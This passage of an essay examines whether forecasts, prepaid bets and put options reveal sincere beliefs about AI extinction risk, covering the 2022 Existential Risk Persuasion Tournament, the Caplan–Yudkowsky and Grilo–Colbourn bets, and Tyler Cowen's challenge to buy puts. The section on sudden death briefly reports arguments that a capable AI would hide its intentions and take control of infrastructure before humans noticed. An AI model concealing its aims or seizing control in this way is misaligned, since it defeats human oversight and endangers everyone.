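To test the method, the researchers asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases and oil prices. One group could win $100 for coming closest to the outcomes. Another could win $100 for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. A control group could win $100 only in a random draw. On the main measure, people who predicted the panel's forecasts did about as well as people who predicted the outcomes, with median error scores of −0.52 and −0.53 (lower is better), against −0.34 in the control group. On a second measure, which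 covered the full range of each person's forecast, people who predicted the outcomes did slightly better.

Paying people to match a good panel's forecasts can make them try harder. But the superforecasters on the panel in the experiment were competing for prizes based on the actual outcomes, which were known within weeks, so anyone who predicted the panel's forecasts was indirectly predicting oil prices. On human extinction, neither the panel nor the people paid to match it can be scored against an outcome.

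Karger and colleagues also note that a forecaster who thinks the other group is biased does best by copying the bias, and that someone who has read an important article in a language few others know does best by ignoring it. They suggest using large teams to address the second problem. If each of 50 people on the other side has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams help less when a researcher's worry comes from years of experience that an article can't convey. Friends on opposing teams could also agree on their answers.

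### The 2022 tournament

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Tetlock (2022) recommended reciprocal scoring for threats to humanity's survival, and the Forecasting Research Institute tried it that year in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, first alone and then in teams. They could earn bonuses for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. On questions about years after 2030, as Hadshar explains, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other superforecasters and experts. Their reciprocal scores depended on how good those predictions were.

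The tournament defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. The table shows the median probability that AI would cause it, for each group and for the fifth of its members with the best reciprocal scores.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
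| AI experts with the best reciprocal scores | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 12%.

These are often called incentivized forecasts, and participants thought harder than people do in an ordinary survey. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single question. But according to Hadshar, reciprocal scoring paid participants for predicting other people's answers. A participant who privately thought the risk was 0.1% could write 10% without lowering that score, as long as they predicted the others' answers correctly. The figures in the table are therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than the choices of Camping's followers, who gave up money.

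Participants who were good at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the danger, and the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that this might justify giving those estimates more weight. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters earned better reciprocal scores than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups did about equally well at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may just know how their peers think. The best-scoring group of AI experts also contained only five people.

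Many of the experts had social ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously. According to the full report, as quoted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, and those who left may have held different views from those who stayed.

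In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look more freely for evidence that confirms their views when they are less likely to be proved embarrassingly wrong. That fits Tabarrok's suspicion of talk without stakes. But someone who expects the danger to come from systems far more capable than those of the mid-2020s should also give unremarkable forecasts for the mid-2020s and alarming ones for 2100.

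The estimates may also depend heavily on the format in which people gave them. In a separate survey by the institute, members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when asked for percentages. An employee of the institute thought the format would have affected tournament participants less, because experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this. If even a small part of the effect carried over to the tournament, it could be larger than the eightfold gap between 0.38% and 3%.

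### What happened to the short-run forecasts

The tournament included questions with earlier deadlines, partly so that researchers could later check whether the most accurate forecasters held particular views about extinction. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters did so by more. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three language and mathematics benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

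Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as weapons and clean energy, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The experts' optimism about technology made them less accurate on green hydrogen. They expected it to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant relationship between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of any long-term risk, so the results do not clearly favor the pessimists.

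Faster progress alone would not have turned the superforecasters into pessimists either. Hadshar reports that, in a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk again, assuming that AI able to replace human labor cheaply would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and still six times with it. Most of the disagreement was about what such systems would do to people, and the Olympiad result is little evidence on that question.

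### Markets that settle themselves

A design by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, tries to fix the weaknesses of paying people to agree. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and give their own. After each forecast there is a fixed small chance that the market closes. The organizer then treats the last forecast as a stand-in for the truth and pays earlier forecasters for moving the market toward it. If the last forecaster gives the event probability r, and someone moved the market from a to b, that person's payment is proportional to

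r × ln(b ÷ a) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − b) ÷ (1 − a)).

The last few forecasters receive a flat fee because they are too close to the end for a fair comparison. Nobody has to wait for extinction to be paid, which avoids the problem that no one could collect winnings afterward.

Earlier forecasts are judged against the last one because the last forecaster has seen all the others. Srinivasan and colleagues show that paying two people to agree does not make them honest. One might try to mislead the other, or move their forecast toward what everybody already believed. When enough people with independent information forecast in between, their information outweighs any attempt to mislead, and honest forecasting becomes the best strategy as long as the others are honest too. The formula also prevents forecasters from profiting by all repeating the same number, because a then equals b and the payment is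 zero.

The proof needs strong assumptions. Everyone must be indifferent to risk, reason perfectly from evidence, and start from the same prior, meaning the same beliefs before receiving any private information. Each person's information must also be independent of everyone else's, given the truth. That assumption is doubtful here, because people who worry about AI have often read the same essays, and so have many of their critics. Srinivasan and colleagues regard empirical tests of the design as the most important work still to do.

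Suppose a pessimist who puts extinction at 50% joins such a market when it stands at 1%, and expects the last forecaster to say 2%. With payments of $100 per unit of the formula, the pessimist would expect to lose about $59 by honestly answering 50% and to earn about 39 cents by answering 2%, and so should say 2%. The proof's assumptions rule this out, because a pessimist with good evidence would expect later forecasters to learn from it and move toward 50%. But in the 2022 tournament, hardly anyone changed their forecast after four months of exchanging arguments, even with bonuses for persuading one another.

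## Prepaid bets on the end of the world

In a prepaid bet, the optimist hands over money at the start, and the pessimist repays it with a premium if the world survives to an agreed date. Garett Jones, an economist at George Mason, called this "uninsurance" on Econlib (2012), because the pessimist is paid up front and pays out only if things turn out fine. Jones suggested $1 today against $2 in twelve years if the pessimist can put up collateral, and perhaps $4 if not. Those terms amount to annual interest of 5.9% and 12.2%. The higher rate compensates the optimist for the risk that the pessimist won't pay, which Jones thought was the real obstacle to such bets.

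Yudkowsky had proposed something similar in 2007, and Hanson immediately objected because he expected such bets to reproduce ordinary interest rates. How much people will agree to repay later to have money now depends on both how impatient they are and whether they expect to have to repay it, and the two are very hard to separate. When LessWrong users discussed Jones's post in *Betting on bad futures* (2012), Yudkowsky conceded the point and wrote that he should have just said "Oops". A little over four years later, he made a prepaid bet anyway.

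### Caplan against Yudkowsky

Caplan (2017) announced that he had paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky would owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned" AI (AI that does not pursue what people want) ended the world before January 1, 2030.

Yudkowsky wrote the terms, under which Caplan wins if "there are still biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth". This makes the bet easy to settle but hard for the pessimist to win. If AI killed nine people in ten, or took permanent control and left people alive, Yudkowsky would still owe the $200. Many people count such outcomes in their p(doom), so the probability that matters for this bet is lower than the one they usually quote. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their own control to end the world. Other clauses pass the winnings and the debt to heirs, and rule out the excuse that an AI might be deceiving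 everyone into thinking they are alive.

Caplan considered Yudkowsky's fear fanciful. He saw himself as mainly betting that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could have doubled his $100 without betting. He thought such high rates very unlikely, but vastly more likely than doomsday.

Yudkowsky explained his side in a comment under the post. In 2016 he had bet that the program AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and that Donald Trump would not become president. He lost both bets, which were for several thousand dollars, even though superforecasters had been on his side each time. Caplan, meanwhile, kept winning. Yudkowsky therefore asked to bet on the end of the world to exploit Caplan's good luck and his own bad luck, and the terms required Caplan to mention this in the announcement. Yudkowsky stressed that the bet did not necessarily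 reflect "a strong epistemic stance", but added that people might draw conclusions from his feeling that survival to 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask of Caplan's luck.

The best-known bet on AI doom began as a joke, and the pessimist who made it warned readers not to treat it as a measure of his beliefs. Its terms are still worth analyzing because Caplan and others have used them since.

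### When the pessimist should accept

Let p be the chance, in the pessimist's opinion, that AI ends the world before the deadline, and T the number of years until then. Let r be the yearly rate at which the pessimist discounts later money for reasons other than extinction, such as impatience or the return on savings. Each dollar received today costs two dollars later, but only if the world survives. The deal pays when

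1 > 2 × (1 − p) ÷ (1 + r)^T,

which is the same as

p > 1 − (1 + r)^T ÷ 2.

The 2017 bet had about 12.9 years to run. A pessimist who discounts future money by 2% a year should accept if they think doom by 2030 is more than about 35% likely. At a 5% discount rate, the threshold drops to 6%. At discount rates above 5.5%, even someone certain that humanity will survive should take Caplan's money.

These numbers illustrate Hanson's objection. Outsiders don't know what r was for Yudkowsky, and a difference of three or four percentage points is enough to turn strong evidence of pessimism into no evidence. The beliefs of Camping's followers were easier to infer because their deadline was days away and they turned down a hundred times the money.

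Steeper terms would reveal more. A registry of members' bets on LessWrong lists one from 2008, in which a user called Unknown paid Yudkowsky $10. Yudkowsky owes $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI without paying attention to its safety and the world does not end. Ignoring interest, that is a good deal for him only if he puts the chance of having to pay below 1%. If he discounts money by 5% a year and expects payment to fall due after 22 years, the threshold rises only to about 3%. Ordinary impatience can't explain accepting those terms, because owing a hundred times the original sum after 22 years amounts to 23% annual interest. But the stake was only $10, and the debt falls due only in a world with superintelligent AI, where $1,000 might be worth very little.

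The same registry has a 2012 bet between Yudkowsky and another user that sets $100 up front against $200 in 2112, again adjusted for inflation. This amounts to a century-long loan at 0.7% a year. People who don't expect the world to end would also gladly borrow at that rate, so accepting the $100 isn't evidence of believing that it will.

### A cheaper bet at the bank

Under Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the deal differed from any other loan, and whether he would have to pay back his mortgage if the world ended. iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* compares the two using an example in which an optimist pays a pessimist $100 today and the pessimist repays $200 in ten years. These payments are identical to those of a balloon loan at 7.18% a year, on which the borrower pays nothing until the end. A bank that made such a loan would go unpaid after extinction, just as Caplan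 would.

Suppose a pessimist can borrow from a bank at 3% after inflation. Over 12.9 years, a debt of $100 grows to $146 at the bank, compared with $200 owed to Caplan. If AI kills everyone, neither debt is repaid. The bank loan is therefore cheaper in the only case where the pessimist has to pay, whatever the value of p. Anyone who can borrow for the whole period at less than 5.5% after inflation does better with a bank loan than with the bet.

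The bank loan's advantage shrinks as the pessimist becomes more certain. Borrowing from the bank instead of Caplan saves the pessimist $54 if the world survives, which is worth $48.60 on average to someone who puts the chance of doom at 10% and 54 cents to someone who puts it at 99%. Someone nearly sure of extinction would hardly care which lender they used, and might choose Caplan because he doesn't ask for proof of income. Few banks still offer balloon loans, and most of those that do want land as security.

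Still, many people who worry about AI have a mortgage or could get one, and a mortgage is a better version of the bet Caplan offers. They can refuse his terms and believe everything they say, so a refusal is very weak evidence of insincerity.

Accepting is hard to interpret for a related reason. A pessimist who takes Caplan's $100 when they could have borrowed it at 3% agrees to repay $54 more than the loan would have required. Sumner suggested that they get attention in return, since two prominent intellectuals have gone on record with their predictions. The overpayment is still some evidence of sincerity, because it is due only if the world survives. Its expected cost is $27 for someone who thinks doom is 50% likely and $54 for someone who is only pretending, but a $27 difference will not deter many people who want publicity.

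### Colbourn's bets

Greg Colbourn, an investor, has made larger bets on shorter deadlines. He supports PauseAI, a group that campaigns to stop companies developing the most powerful AI systems. In 2024 he thought AI as capable as people was at most five years away and would have about a 90% chance of causing doom. Vasco Grilo, a donor in the effective altruism movement, put the annual risk of human extinction over the next decade at about one in ten million.

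The two published their terms in Grilo (2024), *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organization of his choice in January 2028. Grilo had given 78% of his past donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but he had come to think animal welfare was a better cause and saw the bet as a way to give more to it. Allowing for some risk that Colbourn would not pay, he expected the bet to add about $8,700 to his donations.

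Grilo counted the term as 3.67 years. Doubling money in that time requires a real return of 20.8% a year. If Colbourn discounts later money by 5% a year, he should accept the bet only if he thinks the chance of doom by the deadline is above 40%. At 2% a year, the threshold is 46%. Colbourn's median date for human extinction was shortly after January 2028, which implies a chance of slightly under 50%, so his bet was narrowly consistent with his stated belief.

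By the same arithmetic, Grilo's acceptance of the bet is almost no evidence that he puts the risk as low as one in ten million. He could have kept his money in shares, for which he assumed a real return of 5% a year. Over 3.67 years that would multiply it by 1.20, so he needed a 60% chance of receiving double. Someone who gave humanity a 30% chance of extinction by 2028 could have taken his side, as long as they trusted Colbourn to pay.

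Colbourn also had reasons to accept the bet even if his p had been much lower. He said that a donation to PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than one twice as large in 2028. He also expected his risky investments to return more than 200% over the period if the world survived, which would need only a tenth of his start-ups to do very well. Either reason would justify borrowing at 20.8% a year, so his r was above the rate at which the threshold disappears. The value he put on early donations reflects his fear that the danger is close, but an activist who gave doom a 10% chance and thought the next few years would decide whether governments acted might value them just as highly.

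Colbourn wrote that his main motive was to show how serious he was and to get people who dismiss the risk to do the same. Forum members thought the bet was an expensive way to do this. Zach Stein-Perlman argued that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI, and paid back about €15,000 four years later. Colbourn answered that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, but the rate might go above 15% and he could lose the collateral. Over 3.67 years, a debt of €10,000 grows to about €14,200 at a steady 10% and to about €16,700 at 15%. Even the higher figure is €3,300 less than he owes Grilo before inflation. If the world survives, he will have paid roughly that difference to signal his seriousness and avoid risking his collateral.

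A premium of thousands of euros is much better evidence of commitment than Yudkowsky's $54. But someone can be committed to a cause without assigning a particular probability to the outcome, and one commenter disliked mixing the two. The commenter thought people should not present a bet that loses money on average as a statement of their beliefs when they hope to recover the loss in publicity. Another agreed that such signaling makes bets a worse guide to what people believe. Colbourn denied that he was losing money on average, citing a 50% chance of never having to repay and the returns he expected on his investments.

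Grilo offered a defense that applies to any pessimist. He argued that pessimists should borrow from banks until the next loan costs as much as the best available bet, and then use both. Someone who turns down a bet because loans are cheaper should therefore be looking for more loans. This is sound advice for a pessimist who has reached their credit limit, which most people reach sooner than they would like. But it doesn't help an observer tell whether someone who refuses a bet has reached that limit.

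*Legal template for conditional gift deed* (bruce, 2025) sets out another deal that Colbourn made, in March 2025. The forum user bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, and Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation, provided that more than a billion biological humans were alive on each date. The total is only one and a half times the gift, but part of it is due early, so the rate is again about 21% a year. The billion-person condition also favors the pessimist more than Yudkowsky's clause does, since Colbourn would owe nothing even if a catastrophe left as many as a billion people alive.

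### The same terms with less time to run

Caplan (2026), in *Bet On It*, announced on April 21 that he had made the 2017 bet again, this time with Colbourn. Caplan paid $250, and Colbourn will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030. The repayment is still double the original payment and the deadline is the same, but this bet lasts only 3.7 years.

| Bet | Paid at the start | Owed if the world survives | Years | Real yearly rate | p needed if r is 2% | p needed if r is 5% |
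|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 12.9 | 5.5% | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.67 | 20.8% | 46% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 3.7 | 20.6% | 46% | 40% |

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan called the 2026 bet a much better deal for him than the first one. He added that pessimists should think the opposite, because AI had developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected, which ought to make his defeat more foreseeable. That holds only if their estimate of the danger has risen a great deal. With r at 5%, the 2017 bet was worth taking for anyone who thought AI had at least a 0.5% chance of ending the world in each year until 2030. The 2026 bet requires nearly 13% a year. A pessimist whose estimate had risen tenfold since 2017, from 0.5% to 5% a year, should have accepted the old bet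 and refused the new one.

Most of the people whose warnings made news in September 2026 should refuse it too. Hubinger put the risk at more than 10% within a decade, and Amodei's 25% had no deadline. Even if Amodei meant a 25% chance of human extinction by 2030, he would expect to lose money on Caplan's terms at any ordinary interest rate. Someone who put the risk at Hubinger's 10% and discounted later money by 5% a year would accept a ten-year bet only if the optimist settled for a return of about 6% a year, slightly more than shares have returned.

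Caplan also remarked that sincere pessimists would be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, a claim about their finances in general rather than these bets.

### Spending the money and repaying it

Simon Lermen, who writes about AI risk, argues that prepayment does not make sense for either side. If the pessimist spends the money, the optimist has no reason to expect it back. If the pessimist saves it, along with enough to cover the doubled repayment, they can't use any of that money before the world ends.

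One reply is that payment can fall due later than the bet is decided. The pessimist could spend everything before January 2030 and, if the world is still there, have another year to earn the money. This differs from moving the bet's deadline back a year because AI killing everyone in 2030 would not count as a win for the pessimist, though in practice it would still cancel the debt. On Caplan's 2026 terms, the extra year would also cut the loan's real interest rate from 20.6% to 15.9%. Later payment solves the problem for a pessimist who can count on future earnings, but the optimist then has to trust someone with no savings.

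In the 2012 discussion of Jones's post, people had made the same point about future earnings and also suggested using property. A pessimist can pledge a house as collateral and keep living in it, which gives the optimist some security without tying up money the pessimist wants to spend. One participant objected that the pessimist would do just as well to sell the house and skip the bet, but she would then need somewhere else to live until the world ended.

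Lermen's dilemma also assumes someone who is close to certain of doom. A pessimist with €100,000 in savings who thinks humanity has an even chance of surviving to 2028 has good reason to keep most of those savings in case it does. They can spend all of Grilo's €10,000 now and pay him €20,000 later from savings they were keeping anyway. Colbourn said he planned to keep about half of his money for this reason.

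That example answers Lermen but exposes a worse problem, which Stein-Perlman raised about Colbourn's bet. The pessimist with €100,000 could have spent €10,000 of their own savings instead of betting with Grilo. With returns of 5% a year, they would have been about €12,000 poorer in 2028 instead of €20,000 poorer. Spending savings is like borrowing at the rate those savings earn, which is usually the cheapest credit available. Yudkowsky seems to have told Colbourn much the same, and another forum member urged him to give the money to PauseAI directly instead of locking up twice as much to raise it.

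On financial grounds alone, a prepaid bet at 20% a year suits only the few pessimists who expect the end within a few years, have good earnings ahead of them, and can neither draw on savings nor borrow from a bank. A junior researcher might fit. Colbourn fits only because he expected his investments to grow so fast that he did not want to sell them. A wealthy person may decline simply because the bet is a bad deal, and one who accepts probably has a motive other than money.

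### Whether the pessimist will pay

An optimist who sees no chance of extinction still has to worry about being repaid. To break even, Caplan needed to be 94% sure in 2017 that Yudkowsky would pay if he could have earned 5% a year after inflation elsewhere, or 65% sure if he could have earned 2%. One of Caplan's readers thought the bet's value depended most on whether both men, or their estates, would remember it in 2030 and bother to settle.

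Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's credit risk was connected to his beliefs about AI. The more firmly someone expects the world to end, the less reason they have to keep money for afterwards. A participant in the 2012 discussion said more bluntly that belief in doom next year is evidence that a person can't be trusted with a loan. This is a problem for a test of sincerity, because careful optimists will prefer to bet with pessimists who have good savings and plan for old age, whose pessimism looks least sincere.

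One critic on the forum argued that a pessimist who was almost certain of doom, and who thought money might help prevent it, would be crazy not to spend everything and deal with the damage to their reputation in the unlikely event that anyone survived. The critic, who was not a pessimist but was considering such bets, found it hard to see how anybody could accept one in good faith. Colbourn rejected this, saying that using up shared resources for short-term gain was the attitude that had led to the danger, and that he valued his reputation more than the sums at stake. Grilo found it reassuring that Colbourn was acting for a cause, and expected him to be no more worried in 2027 than he was in 2024.

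People who did not know Colbourn wanted more than his word. One offered between $1,000 and $10,000 if a building or similar asset secured the debt. Colbourn was willing to put up a house, but he had heard from someone who had consulted a lawyer that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. Another forum member warned that the law might treat such a bet as a home loan, subject to mortgage rules, and that a court might find the interest rate illegally high. That is why bruce arranged a conditional gift and published the wording for others to copy, while admitting that it did not guarantee enforcement. Leaving the stakes with a third party raises the spend-or-save problem again, because the pessimist can't spend money someone else is holding.

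### The optimists who did not take the money

Before the bet with Grilo, Colbourn had spent nearly a year offering similar terms on the social network X. Anyone could give him money and get back twice as much after five years, up to a limit of $250,000. By April 2024 one person had accepted, for about $30.

The offer would have doubled an optimist's money in five years, a return of 14.9% a year before inflation, and the man making it said he would sell a rental house if he had to. If turning down a bet shows that pessimists don't believe in doom, the same logic would imply that the optimists on X secretly did. Doubt about repayment is a simpler explanation. An optimist whose savings would otherwise earn 7% a year needs a 70% chance of being repaid to break even. To refuse because of AI alone, they would have to think that doom within five years was more than 30% likely, and almost none of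 them can have thought that. But it is quite reasonable to give a stranger on the internet less than a 70% chance of repaying a large sum in five years. Many people who would have liked the offer probably never saw it.

Events after Grilo published the bet support this explanation. Several forum members offered to take Grilo's side, most for $1,000 to $10,000 and one for a six-figure sum. Although they belonged to the same community as Colbourn and could judge how much his reputation meant to him, he had trouble finding a way to guarantee payment that satisfied them. Some of the volunteers were also worried about AI themselves and doubted only that it would kill everyone by 2027. Colbourn thought a bet against people who were mostly on his side made a poor signal. He wanted to bet against an effective accelerationist ("e/acc"), someone who wants AI to develop faster and regards his fears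 as nonsense.

Caplan would have been a suitable opponent. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* he wrote that, despite Yudkowsky's many followers, nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him until Colbourn did. But in April 2024 Colbourn wrote that he had tried and failed to interest Caplan, and asked anyone in touch with Caplan to mention the offer. Caplan may never have received the message. He bet with Colbourn two years later, staking $250, a thousandth of the most Colbourn had offered to accept. Neither the delay nor the size of the stake is a good reason to think Caplan was privately afraid of AI.

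## Tyler Cowen's challenge to buy put options

Tyler Cowen asks people who fear AI whether they are "short the market", meaning whether they would gain if share prices fell. Anyone with a brokerage account can make this bet, whereas a prepaid bet needs an optimist who will pay first and a pessimist whom the optimist trusts to repay. Many reply that nobody can short the apocalypse. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he writes with Tabarrok, Cowen answered that they could profit from early signs of trouble. They could short some markets or buy contracts that gain value when prices swing widely, then send the profits to Somalia to relieve suffering for a few years before the world ended.

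In August 2026, Cowen made the challenge more specific in *Mistakes in financial economics*. He advised people worried about AI to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options with strike prices far below the market price, and to regard the money as a mistaken insurance policy if they turned out to be wrong. He said those who knew little about finance could ask an AI for help. He believed that few if any worriers were doing this, though he gave no count, and suggested that deep down they sense AI "really won't be that bad after all".

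### Short sales and puts

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and later buys the same number to return to the lender. Someone who shorts a share at $100 and buys it back at $60 keeps $40, less fees. If the price rises to $200, the short seller loses $100, and the potential loss has no limit. The broker also demands more collateral as the price rises. If AI makes companies far more valuable for five years and then kills everyone, a person who predicted this and shorted their shares at the start would go bankrupt well before the end.

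The buyer of a put option pays a premium for the right to sell something at a fixed price, the strike price, until the option expires. The most the buyer can lose is the premium, which happens if the market price stays above the strike price.

Take a fund that tracks the whole stock market and trades at $100 a share. Suppose a one-year put with a strike price of $60 costs 50 cents per share, an invented premium but a plausible one. Cowen's $5,000 then buys puts on 10,000 shares. If the fund stands at P dollars when they expire, and P is below 60, they pay

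10,000 × (60 − P).

If the price falls to $50, the puts pay $100,000, or 20 times the premium, and if it falls to $30, they pay $300,000. If it falls only to $65, they pay nothing, although shareholders have lost more than a third of their money. If a drop to $50 were the only possible crash, the puts would break even at a 5% chance of a crash each year.

The buyer can sell a put at a profit while the market is still well above the strike price, because frightened investors pay more for protection. In early 2020 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about a third in five weeks as COVID-19 spread. It never fell to 40% below its starting price, but the owner of a put with a strike price at that level could have sold it at a large profit during the panic. The index had recovered by August, so an owner who waited would have missed that profit. Wei Dai, a computer scientist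 well known on LessWrong, reported making a lot of money from such a trade.

Prices also have to fall quickly for the puts to pay off. Suppose someone worried about AI buys a one-year put every January with a strike price 40% below the current price, and the market drops by 20% a year for three years. The market loses almost half its value, but every put expires worthless.

Finally, put buyers profit only if someone can pay them. Crashes can ruin the people who sell puts, as happened to the trader Victor Niederhoffer, whose fund collapsed in 1997. Cowen's August post quotes his view that investors should never be short overall. Clearing houses guarantee payment on exchange-traded options when a seller fails, which protects buyers in an ordinary crash. That guarantee is worth much less if the disaster has shut down the banks or the power grid, and nothing if the buyer has no time left to spend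 the money.

### Boom, then sudden death

In his August post, Cowen replied to the science writer Tom Chivers. Chivers's median expectation was that AI would boost the economy enormously, which would make shorting a terrible idea. He also saw a small but serious risk that AI would kill everyone, which would make shorting pointless.

Cowen's answer was to buy the puts and keep the rest of the money in shares. This deals with Chivers's first point, because in a boom the shares would gain far more than the $5,000 a year the puts would cost. It doesn't deal with the second, because a put, like a short sale, is useless to an investor who has died. For that, Cowen relied on his view that many, and perhaps almost all, of the bad scenarios include periods of great worry and catastrophe in which people could cash in their puts well before everyone died.

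A Twitter user rejected that claim, arguing that AI systems will already control all infrastructure by the time any humans worry about a takeover. Participants at a conference in Berkeley had made a similar argument to Cowen in 2024, saying that a highly capable AI would hide its intentions. Cowen responded in *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* that the Twitter user was already a human worrying about a takeover. He found it absurd, though not strictly contradictory, to foresee the danger but assume that other people and investors would never notice it as cyberattacks and other problems multiplied. He asked why the worrier holds the view so strongly if the coming evidence will persuade nobody else.

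That is a good question for anyone who says the evidence is growing. The question is less troubling for someone whose fear rests on an argument about what much more capable systems would do, because that person may not expect small disasters first. People can also become worried without share prices falling. A fund manager who believes that AI will kill everyone in three years has no financial reason to sell unless other investors will also sell within that time, and selling before they do means missing the boom. Anthropic, for example, was still preparing its stock market listing when Coxon's warning spread.

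Cowen added that someone who buys puts out of savings and then dies suddenly has lost nothing, because they never had to reduce their spending. He is right, so the puts cost money only if humanity survives. Invested in shares returning 7% a year instead, $5,000 a year would grow to about $74,000 over a decade. A worrier who expects a boom could afford to give that up. But the puts would also pay nothing in the event of sudden death, so Chivers would still need to believe in Cowen's intermediate catastrophes to have a reason to buy them.

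### Which shares, and when

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, raised further objections, which Cowen summarized in the same post. One was that people worried about AI don't know which companies to bet against. Cowen replied that if this is a big problem, the risk can't be very systemic. A put on a broad index solves the problem in most cases, but not if AI companies make up much of the index and keep rising while everyone else's prospects get worse.

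Another objection was that worriers don't know when the trouble will come. Cowen thought that anyone who expects calamitous events in the next ten years, and sees mounting evidence for them, should be buying some puts anyway. He didn't think this required ten-year options. Buying a new put every year avoids having to choose a date, but it means paying every year, and puts on stock indexes have historically cost more on average than they paid out, because many investors want protection from crashes and sellers charge for it.

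Some people worried about AI risk had also told Cowen that markets are bad at pricing such long-term risks. He thought this was all the more reason to buy puts. That would be true if the mispricing made puts too cheap and investors were going to correct it before the catastrophe, because the buyer earns nothing from a mistake that nobody corrects by then.

### The bullish worriers

Matthew Yglesias, a political commentator, predicted that his own answer would not satisfy Cowen either. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reported that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him bullish investment advice. They told him to buy shares in Nvidia, which he did, and to get a job at Anthropic and collect stock, which he did not. Some recommend buying large amounts of out-of-the-money call options on index funds. A call gives its owner the right to buy at a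 fixed price, rather than to sell as a put does, so these options pay off only if the market rises a great deal.

Yglesias explained this by splitting the worriers' view into the claim that AI progress will be transformative and the claim that this has a nontrivial chance of leading to human extinction. They want new policies because of the possibility of extinction, but the prospect of transformation matters more to an investor. In financial terms, he wrote, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. He found it a little embarrassing for them that their position is so hard to distinguish from optimism about AI.

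Cowen had dismissed this kind of evidence in August. He called long positions easy bets, because shares bought for a completely mistaken reason still earn a normal return for their risk. In his view, only a person's shorts, explicit or implicit, reveal what they really think. That is a fair criticism of owning Nvidia, but not of buying the calls. If the market doesn't soar, the calls expire worthless and the buyer loses the whole premium, as can happen with Cowen's puts. Buying them is good evidence that someone expects a transformation, but not that they fear it, since an optimist would buy the same calls.

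*The end times portfolio is long*, a November 2024 post on the blog Model Thinking, makes a more formal case for holding shares. It considers an investor who can hold a safe bond, a risky AI share and a risky share in something else. In this model, a higher chance of doom gives the investor a reason to spend more now, but does not change how they should divide what they still invest, because extinction would make the bond as worthless as the shares. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reprints part of the post.

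The standard formula for a single risky asset shows the same thing. If the asset's average return is m, the safe return is r, the asset's volatility is v, and a is the investor's aversion to risk, the fraction of savings to put in the asset is

(m − r) ÷ (a × v²).

Under the formula, which does not include the chance of extinction, someone whose risk aversion (a) is 2 should put 62.5% of their savings in an asset that returns five percentage points more than bonds and has a volatility of 20%.

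The result assumes that returns behave the same way every year until the end. Cowen expects share prices to fall before an AI disaster, and a model that included such falls could justify some protection against them. Even then, the advice to hold shares is compatible with Cowen's, since he told people worried about AI to keep most of their money invested.

### What the puts would reveal

In the outcomes below, the worrier buys a one-year put every year, with a strike price 40% below the current market price, and holds it until it expires.

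| Course of events | Result for the worrier |
|---|---|
| AI raises profits and nothing goes badly wrong | The puts expire worthless |
| AI raises profits until a sudden takeover kills everyone | The puts expire worthless |
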